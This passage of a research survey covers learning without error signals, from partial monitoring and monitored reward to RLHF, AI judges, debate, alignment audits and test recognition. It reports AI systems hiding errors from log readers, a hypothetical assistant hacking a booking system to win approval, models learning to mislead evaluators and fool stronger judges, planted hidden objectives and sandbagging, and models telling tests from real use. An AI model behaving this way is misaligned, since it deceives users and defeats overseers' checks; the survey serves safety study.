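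A learner can have low regret and still make many errors. If half of all emails are spam and c is 0.6, the best single action is wrong half the time, and a filter with low regret does about as badly. Real filters do better by reading the email. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see such information before they act, and compares them with the best rule for using it. Their regret grows with the number of rounds at the same rates.

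### Global and local observability

The classification depends on whether the learner can estimate how much better one action is than another. Actions a and b are globally observable if there is a function v of actions and symbols such that

Σ_k v(k, Φ_ki) = L_ai − L_bi for every outcome i,

where the sum runs over all actions k. To compare "spam" with "not spam," v can be −1 for "don't know" with symbol 1, +1 for "don't know" with symbol 2, and 0 for both guesses. The sum is then −1 for spam and +1 for a genuine email, as required.

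The filter takes only one action per email, so it divides v by the probability of choosing that action, which makes the estimate correct on average. Without "don't know," no function v works, because the filter would always receive symbol 1. The sum would then be the same for both outcomes, but it has to equal −1 for one and +1 for the other.

Local observability is a stricter condition. Each action may be best for some range of outcome probabilities, and two actions are neighbors if their ranges share a border. Neighbors are locally observable if the learner can compare them using only their own symbols and those of any action that ties with them along the whole border.

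If c is above 1/2, the two guesses are neighbors, with a border at 50% spam. Comparing them requires "don't know," which has a higher expected loss than either guess at that border, so they are not locally observable. If c is below 1/2, the range where "don't know" is best lies between the ranges where each guess is best. Each guess then borders only on "don't know," and its symbols are enough to compare it with either guess.

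A game is globally or locally observable if every pair of neighbors is. Lattimore and Szepesvári's theorem puts every finite game into one of four classes:

| Class | Condition | Worst-case regret | For a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No neighbors, so one action is always best | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
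| Hopeless | Not globally observable | n | 1,000,000 |

### What paid inspection changes

The spam game is learnable because the filter can ask questions, and the loss assigned to a question determines whether the game is easy or hard. Asking is worthwhile even if a question adds more loss than a mistake, because the answer can improve the guesses on many later emails. If the filter could only guess, its guarantee per email would be no better after a billion emails than after a million. This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' result that unlabeled inputs alone cannot identify a model's accuracy, and it supports paying for inspections such as audits.

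Balagopalan and colleagues apply the theory to a service that has a cheap, weak language model and an expensive, strong one. For each prompt, a router either serves the weak model's answer or pays for the strong model's. The router can find out whether the weak answer was right only by paying for the strong one, which the researchers assume is always correct. If the loss from a wrong answer is five times the price of a query to the strong model, the router should serve weak answers only when their chance of being wrong is below 20%, and it can estimate that chance only by sometimes paying for strong answers. The game is locally observable because paying for the strong answer is one of the two actions the router compares. But if both models make the same mistake, the router will count the weak answer as correct.

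A lender's decision to approve or refuse a loan has the same structure, so the theory supports approving some applicants who look unpromising, as Kreditech did.

A learner does not need an error signal if one action is best in every possible case. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, give an example in which one action always earns a reward of 1, another earns 0, and the learner gets no informative feedback. Always choosing the first action gives zero regret. But if the learner cannot rule out that this action does harm, the game becomes hopeless, even though the feedback is the same. Whether developers can do without a signal therefore depends on which possibilities they can rule out beforehand.

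### Monitored Markov decision processes

In partial monitoring, an action does not affect later rounds, but a robot's actions change its surroundings and may also determine whether anyone is there to judge its work. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for such cases.

An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. The monitored version adds a monitor, which either shows the agent its reward or replaces it with ⊥, meaning "unobserved." A hidden reward still counts toward the agent's total. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who stops watching. The task is the same, and the supervisor would have given the same rewards, but the agent no longer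 sees them.

The monitor has its own states, which the agent may be able to change by giving up some reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent sees a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which reduces its reward.

Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that anything untested is excellent until they observe otherwise. In the corridor, such an agent collects the nearer coin, does not observe the reward, and keeps its high value estimates for both coins. It never pushes the button, because pushing reduces its reward and both coins already look excellent. To learn the coins' values, it must push the button even though that looks worse than the alternatives. Once it has learned them, the best policy is to collect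 the large coin without pushing the button.

Sometimes no action reveals a reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call reward functions indistinguishable if the agent could never tell them apart. They divide problems as follows:

- A problem is solvable if some policy is optimal for all the indistinguishable reward functions.
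- It is unsolvable if no policy is.
- An unsolvable problem is hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of them, as happens when the agent never sees any reward.

### Assuming the worst about unseen rewards

An agent can still follow a cautious rule when a problem is unsolvable. Kazemipour and colleagues assume that every reward the agent can never see has the lowest possible value, and look for the best policy under that assumption, which they call minimax-optimal.

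Suppose an agent can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see. The cautious agent goes up. If a treasure worth more than the gold lies to the left, the agent misses out on the difference every time and never finds out. An AI system that followed the same rule, and whose users rated few of its answers, could avoid many useful tasks only because nobody ever rates them.

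Caution can also stop an agent from looking for rewards that it could observe. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episodes. In some, the agent seeks out rewards it has not yet observed. In the others, it follows the best policy it can find while assuming the worst about the rewards still missing.

The agent's policy provably comes close to the cautious optimum in all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor shows a reward 5% of the time, the limit is 20 times what it would be if the monitor always showed it. A lower bound for a simpler problem suggests that a better algorithm could not avoid this dependence.

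The algorithm was tested in a grid where a treasure was worth 1, some gold 0.1 and a snake −10. Some other cells were worth −10, but the agent could never see this. It could press a button to turn on the monitor, which lowered its reward by 0.2 per step. The algorithm learned the cautious policy even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, though learning took much longer. An earlier algorithm that did not assume the worst kept entering the cells with hidden rewards. Giving the new algorithm information about how the monitor worked cut the number of steps it needed by about 30%.

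The experiment shows that an agent can learn this caution, but it gives little evidence about what the agent might lose by being cautious. The hidden cells were as bad as the algorithm assumed, so avoiding them was the right choice. The algorithm would also have avoided them if they had contained treasure.

### Guessing rewards in unmonitored places

An agent may do better by predicting the rewards it cannot see. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants in a 10-by-10 room. The robot's reward was 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for watering a wet one, and -0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It saw these rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network learned to predict them, and the robot used the network's predictions throughout the room.

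The robot watered plants about as well in the right half as in the left. The problem is formally unsolvable because the definitions allow the rewards in the right half to be completely different. The prediction succeeded because plants need water in both halves, which the visible rewards suggested but could not prove.

The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one lost a point, but the robot never observed the loss. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different in its input. This resembles the value errors of CoinRun's agents. All the rewards the robot had received were correct, and it watered competently, but it had learned too broad a rule about what to water.

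As a remedy, the researchers trained 500 reward models on the same visible rewards. Where these models disagree, the right reward is uncertain. To make a policy cautious, the researchers drew ten models at a time and maximized the policy's average reward under the few that gave it the lowest reward, or under only the lowest one.

With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type of plant about four times per episode, roughly as often as ordinary plants, although this figure varied widely between runs. Compared with this single-model policy, the most cautious policy watered the unfamiliar type about a fifth as often and ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often.

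This test was easier than the one with hidden cacti because the left half now contained cacti too, so the robot had already seen that watering some plants was a mistake. If all 500 models had learned only from plants that needed water, they might have agreed that everything with leaves needs it. The test also does not show that leaving the unfamiliar plants dry was right, because the robot would have been just as cautious if those plants had needed water.

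### Corrupted reward channels

Work on monitored Markov decision processes assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the correct reward or none. This assumption fits a supervisor who is sometimes absent, but not one who approves bad work.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may be wrong. In state s, the true reward is R(s), but the agent observes C_s(R(s)), where C_s is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In one example, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race.

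"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) proves an impossibility result for an agent that cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function (the map from true to observed reward). If rewards range from 0 to 1, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and a different corruption function makes the agent observe the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step.

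Suppose that over 100 steps, the best policy in the first world earns 90 and the worst earns 10. In the mirror world, the best policy also earns 90. An agent that earns 80 in the first world has a regret of 10 there, but it earns only 20 in the mirror world, for a regret of 70. Any other agent's two regrets also add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more. Exploring longer does not help, because the agent sees the same rewards in both worlds.

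Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this result is unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption breaks any connection between true and observed rewards. They therefore made the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can move freely, many states have high rewards, and only a few states are corrupt. Even then, an agent that maximizes observed reward and a Bayesian agent that tries to allow for corruption both fail on some problems. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both agents' long-run regret can reach 0.99 per step.

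The Bayesian agent fails because it settles on the state that looks best given everything it has observed. In another world with the same observed rewards, that state is the worst and a different one is the best. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen. The result applies to almost every set of initial beliefs the agent might have.

An agent can overcome this problem if it gets better evidence. An ordinary agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no evidence against a falsely high reward observed in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for example from a person's careful evaluation of it. If at most q states give corrupt information, such an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. If q is 2, observations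 from five states are enough, because at least three will be correct and form a majority.

This majority vote works only if most of the observations are reliable. That is plausible when a faulty sensor corrupts what the agent sees from one place, but less plausible when people misjudge an outcome, since five reviewers who believe the same false claim will all approve the same bad result. Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgments probably need a different analysis. Their impossibility result still holds if every source might be consistently wrong.

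### Applying the theory to deployed models

These results describe the worst case. In a hopeless game, no learner can guarantee low regret, but a learner may still do well by luck or because its assumptions are true. A filter that calls every email genuine makes few mistakes if spam is rare, even if it never receives feedback. A deployed system with the right goal can also work well without an error signal, though its developers may be unable to confirm that it does.

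A learner in partial monitoring also knows the loss and feedback matrices, so it knows the loss of each action under every possible outcome. It just doesn't know which outcome occurred. A system with a value error may observe the outcome accurately and still evaluate it by the wrong standard. Its developers may know the right standard, but for a task such as giving good advice, they would struggle to write down a loss for every action and outcome.

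Finally, the learner in these theories keeps changing its behavior as feedback arrives, while many deployed models have fixed weights. The favorable rates do not apply to a fixed model by itself, even if someone inspects its work every day. The developers and the model together can count as a learner, but only if the developers act on what they find. If they release a new version every three months and the model answers a million questions in between, all those answers come from the same policy, so an inspection on the first day cannot improve any of them.

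## Human and AI judges in place of labels

Inspecting a model's work helps if the inspector can tell good work from bad. A program can check whether an agent reached a coin, but most tasks people give language models, such as summarizing a long report or planning a large piece of software, have no labels. Developers instead ask a judge, either a person or another AI model, to rate the output. The rating records how good the output looked to the judge, so it leaves out any fault the judge could not see.

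### Ratings as a reward and as a monitor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, turns ratings into a reward in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices and gives each output a score.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its score.

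The second step requires an assumption about how people choose. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use a standard one:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(a) − G(b)))),

where G(a) is the value to the person of everything that happened in case a, and β measures how reliably they choose the better case. If β is 1 and a is worth 2 points more than b, the person chooses a 88% of the time. A reward model works backward from the 88% to the 2 points. With enough comparisons, it can recover every value up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behavior is best. RLHF would therefore teach the right goal if people saw everything that happened and chose in this way.

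Developers also use ratings to monitor a system after release. Users click thumbs up or down, or an AI judge scores a sample of conversations. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT reads web pages its users never see, yet those users rate its answers.

In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and clicks thumbs up. If the developers train on that click, they reward the hacking, and if they use it to monitor the assistant, they count the booking as a success. The restaurant's records contain evidence of the error, but the user never looks at them.

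### Judges who see part of the outcome

Lang and colleagues work out what RLHF teaches when people see only part of what happened. Let O(s) be what a person sees when events s occur, and let B(s′ | O(s)) be the probability they then give to events s′. They rate the case by its average value under these beliefs:

G_obs(s) = Σ over s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

A reward model trained on their choices learns G_obs instead of G, so the agent learns to produce whatever looks best to them.

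In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and a person reads only a log. The agent can install a package normally, skip it, or install it with a command that hides error messages. If the log does not mention the package, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

An example with invented values shows how this rewards hiding errors. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 5, a skipped installation 0, and a failure with a visible error −3. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the user later relies on software that isn't there. When the log is empty, the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure.

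| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the person reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −1 |

Training on this person's choices would teach the agent to hide errors. With these values, the person would prefer normal installation only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 60%. Lang and colleagues trained small agents on the choices of a simulated person, and the agents switched from hiding errors to normal installation exactly where the theory predicted.

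Their main theorem concerns any policy that looks best to the person but is not truly best. Let J be a policy's true average value and J_obs its average value as the person sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the person overrates what happens, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underrate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

When RLHF prefers a policy over a truly optimal one that looks worse, the preferred policy has a higher apparent value J_obs but a lower true value J. Its overestimation error E⁺ must therefore be higher, its underestimation error E⁻ must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a policy looks better while raising E⁺, and "overjustification" when a policy lowers E⁻ by sacrificing true value. An overjustifying agent might, for example, print a long log that nobody wants because a suspicious reader would take silence as a sign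 that it had skipped the job.

The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person, and that the person doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. Someone who knew that the agent always hid its errors would not be reassured by a log that showed no errors. If the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, the gap between J and J_obs would disappear.

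Developers might instead try to correct for what the person cannot see. Lang and colleagues prove that this can fail even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the person's beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The person's choices therefore reveal only an average of the two cases' values, so a reward function that greatly favors hiding errors could fit those choices perfectly. In four small tests, correcting for the person's limited view led to the best policy three times, whereas ordinary RLHF never did. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because they had predicted from their theory that the person's choices would leave the ambiguity unresolved.

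### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model on an imitation of human approval makes real people worse at spotting its errors. They chose tasks with known answers so they could compare approval with correctness.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), then argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a short program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

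For the question task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 easy tests per program on average.

The table compares evaluators' judgments before and after training. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column from questions that the model got wrong both times.

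| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not making less effort.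 Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be fooled too.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not determine whether an answer was right. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model learned to answer with the same letter nearly every time.

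They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the general reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again withheld the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so their claim that missing passages entirely explained it is too strong. They also tested only one of the three conditions and did not repeat the human study.

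Wen's team replies, in a second version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they withheld the passage to imitate people who lack the time to read it. Such situations are real, but a developer would normally try to avoid them, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The repeated experiment is more informative about missing signals, because the same training method taught the model to answer correctly when it and its judge had the passage, and taught it almost nothing when they didn't.

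### AI judges

Developers can afford far more ratings from AI models than from people, and an AI judge can read a long document in seconds. AI judges therefore avoid the shortage of time that Wen and colleagues studied, but a model trained against a judge can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't, using each kind to train models on tasks without checkable answers. A stronger "gold-standard" judge then evaluated the trained models. Reasoning judges produced much better models, provided they had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning and did enough reasoning themselves. But after enough training, a small model with 8 billion parameters learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A judge's ratings can therefore be unreliable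 even when the judge is more capable than the system it rates.

### Debate and other help for judges

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that an opponent will point out faults the judge would have missed. In the restaurant example, an opponent with access to the booking system could show the user the original customer's name.

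*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with human judges who held strong prior beliefs. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points overall, while consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, lowered it by 1.3 points. After debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

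*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured judges' beliefs before the debate to separate its effect from what they already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise they cite, from 50.6% to 58.4%, has a p-value of 1.0 and so offers no statistical support. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

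*VeRA* (2026) reports a larger gain. It used AI judges to check 195 proposed answers to 58 problems, with one correct answer per problem and 137 wrong answers in total. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers per run (18%), while a debate system accepted 3.0 (about 2%). The debate system still rejected 21 of the 58 correct answers, compared with 27.7 for the single judge. Some of the improvement may have come from additional computation, because the debate system could make up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge made one.

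Judges can also get help from a model that criticizes an answer, writes tests for a program, or divides a long task into parts that a person can check separately. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies had tried these methods on subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and co-authors had done so for critiques in 2022. Such errors are the most important test here, because a judge whose help exposes only obvious mistakes would still miss the errors that survive training.

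Help for judges may also become less effective as the systems they supervise improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research from 2025 that measured this in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. At a given gap in ability between supervisor and system, supervision succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the system grew stronger.

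Researchers measured the judges' accuracy in these experiments by comparing their decisions with known answers. They can't do this for a task without labels, so using a judge there requires assuming that its accuracy carries over.

### How many errors a review finds

A developer might hope to make up for a weak judge by reviewing more outputs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 0.1% of a system's outputs contain a certain kind of value error and that a judge reviews 1,000 outputs chosen at random. If the judge recognizes a share q of these errors, the chance of finding at least one in n outputs is

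1 − (1 − 0.001q)ⁿ.

| Share of the errors the judge recognizes | Chance of finding at least one in 1,000 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | About 3,300 |
| 5% | 4.9% | About 60,000 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

A good judge reviewing 1,000 outputs has a substantial chance of missing a rare problem, which reviewing more outputs solves. A judge who recognizes only 5% of the errors needs 18 times as many reviews to have the same chance of catching it.

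Adding judges helps only if they miss different errors. If each of ten judges has an independent 5% chance of recognizing an error, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will.

False alarms make rare errors even harder to find. If a good judge wrongly objects to 1% of sound outputs, a review of 1,000 outputs will produce about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct objections. Someone then has to investigate all the objections with a better method than the judge used.

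### Whether judging is easier than doing

Some researchers think judges will probably remain good enough. Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues that an AI system's ability to judge outcomes should carry over to new situations better than its ability to bring them about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Language models also learn a lot about human values from text, where people discuss them constantly. Millidge adds that reward models are often small and easy to train, and that they can be made conservative by scoring any outcome of uncertain value as bad.

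The proof is a favorable example for checking because the checker can see every step, whereas the restaurant user sees only a name in a booking. Checking can be harder than doing even when everything is visible. For example, a programmer can write a piece of software in a day but may never be able to show that nobody can break into it.

The argument from small reward models is also weak, because they are usually built on a large language model and draw on what it has already learned. Caution about uncertain outcomes helps when the judge is uncertain, but on the question task, Wen and colleagues' evaluators more often said they were completely confident in wrong answers after the model was trained. Millidge accepts that a system trained directly against a reward model may find its weak points, particularly if the system is much more powerful. But the system doesn't have to be more powerful,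 as the small model that fooled GPT-4.1 shows.

The best evidence for his broader view is that good behavior learned in one area can spread to others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI with 5% of its reinforcement learning data drawn from conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model scored higher than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, which covered areas including deception, cheating on tasks and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

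In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, yet the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including some that test for deception and for cheating on programming tasks. This is hard to explain if training teaches only narrow habits, and it suggests that developers may not need an error signal for every situation, because feedback in a few areas could prevent errors in many others.

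These results come from the developer's own study, and some come from its internal evaluations. The training data came with written criteria for a good answer, and each evaluation had some way of scoring failure. The study therefore shows that values spread to new areas where researchers know what to look for. It provides much less evidence about faults that neither the criteria nor the evaluations cover.

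*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives a reason to expect misgeneralized values to last. Suppose a model picks up the false rule that logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When it uses the rule to design a bridge, the calculations disagree or the design fails, and a capable model will look for the mistake. Suppose training also gave the model a desire to make people depend on it. No calculation fails when it acts on that desire, and it will remove the desire only if its other values favor doing so. According to the essay, trainers also may not recognize good behavior, because a truly honest model would sometimes tell its raters things they did not want to hear.

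This disagreement is partly about what a model knows and partly about what it has learned to pursue. Dragan once worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know anyone cared about the cards. She now thinks a language model would know, and that the remaining difficulty is making this knowledge part of what training rewards. An assistant trained on its users' clicks might understand that taking another customer's table is wrong, but it would receive the same thumbs up for taking it.

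## Audits, staged tests and asking the model itself

Developers can't learn from a user's thumbs up that their assistant took another customer's table, but they can look for the problem before release. They can audit the assistant for bad habits, stage a test in which the restaurant is full and watch what it does, or ask it how it gets its bookings. These methods produce evidence that ordinary use doesn't, though the evidence rests on assumptions that are hard to check on a real model.

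### Audits of models with a planted fault

An alignment audit is an open-ended search for unintended behavior. If the auditors find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or they missed something, because they have no known answer to check against. Researchers therefore practice on models with a deliberately planted fault. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, a second team investigates without knowing what to look for, and the first team checks the second team's answer.

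Marks and co-authors proposed this protocol in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also mentions a less successful game from 2025, in which prompting models and reading their outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

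People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave agents the model from Marks and co-authors. The agents could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computation. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

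Combining findings can be difficult. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognize which of the ten was right. Anthropic found that the training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning the game, and an outside auditor might have neither. Anthropic also used the game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

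Another of its agents found seven of ten planted behaviors by holding hundreds of probing conversations at once. This produced many possibly concerning transcripts, which a person then had to review.

*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

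| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sends messages and reads the replies | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The audited model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The audited model continues a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
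| Honesty steering | The tool changes the model's internal activity to favor honest answers | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for each tool. Without the helper, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

A good auditing tool can reveal a clue that nobody thought to look for. One planted behavior was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An auditing agent using ordinary chat rarely found it. When a tool made the audited model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

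In other cases the agent had the evidence but did not understand it. One model wrote programs that passed only the specific tests it was given. An interpretability tool found internal features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

Success rates varied widely with how a model had been trained. Some models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, others from example conversations. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group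 but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points in the groups with stronger training against confessing.

A known success rate helps developers interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose they initially think there is a 20% chance that their model has a hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds 58% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to

0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8),

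or about 9.5%. If it finds only 22%, the chance falls to about 16%. Even these figures flatter the audit, since a run in *AuditBench* could make nine wrong guesses and still count as a success.

The calculation also assumes that the audit would find a real fault as often as a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave concentrated traces in a model, which would make planted faults easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. A misgeneralized goal would probably emerge gradually, because nobody writes documents or conversations to teach it.

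### Staged situations

A staged test puts a system in a situation where the intended goal and a suspected proxy goal require different actions, as moving CoinRun's coin did. To build that situation, the tester needs at least a rough idea of the proxy goal. If 20 features never vary in training, a tester could vary them one at a time in 20 tests. Finding a goal that depends on a combination of two features could take up to 190 more. The adversary in minimax-regret training searched for revealing situations automatically, but it needed a reward that was correct in those situations.

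For language models, a tester can describe a situation in words and have another model act it out. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) turns short written instructions into conversations with the model under test. With 111 instructions and 14 leading models, it found faults that nobody had planted, including deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

The instructions also limit what the tests find. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigating agent the results of Petri's standard instructions, many of which offer a model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. The agent detected models that agreed with users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Its overall success rate was 30.9%, below the 35.5% for ordinary chat. The agent had focused on the suspicions raised by the staged conversations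 and explored less on its own.

### When a model recognizes a test

Even a well-chosen test situation is informative only if the system behaves there as it would in use. Language models, unlike CoinRun's agents, can often tell when they are being tested.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this with 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five two-way questions about a record, such as whether it came from a test. The model's score for a record τ was

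P(eval)(τ) = (1/K) Σ v_k,

where K is the number of questions and v_k is 1 if the model's answer to question k pointed to a test and 0 otherwise. They then calculated AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested scored highest in each of the closed-source families from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Needham and co-authors reported values up to 0.83 in 2025, but that figure isn't directly comparable because Li and colleagues used different records and chose the best questions for each model, which can raise a model's AUROC by as much as 0.08.

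Some of the apparent recognition comes from the choice of records. Which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, and all the models under study rated conversations with Claude as more like real use. The researchers partly corrected for this in some analyses. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

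A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, and may not act on the conclusion if it does. The study also assumes that models answer the question honestly, which Li and colleagues acknowledge nobody has tested.

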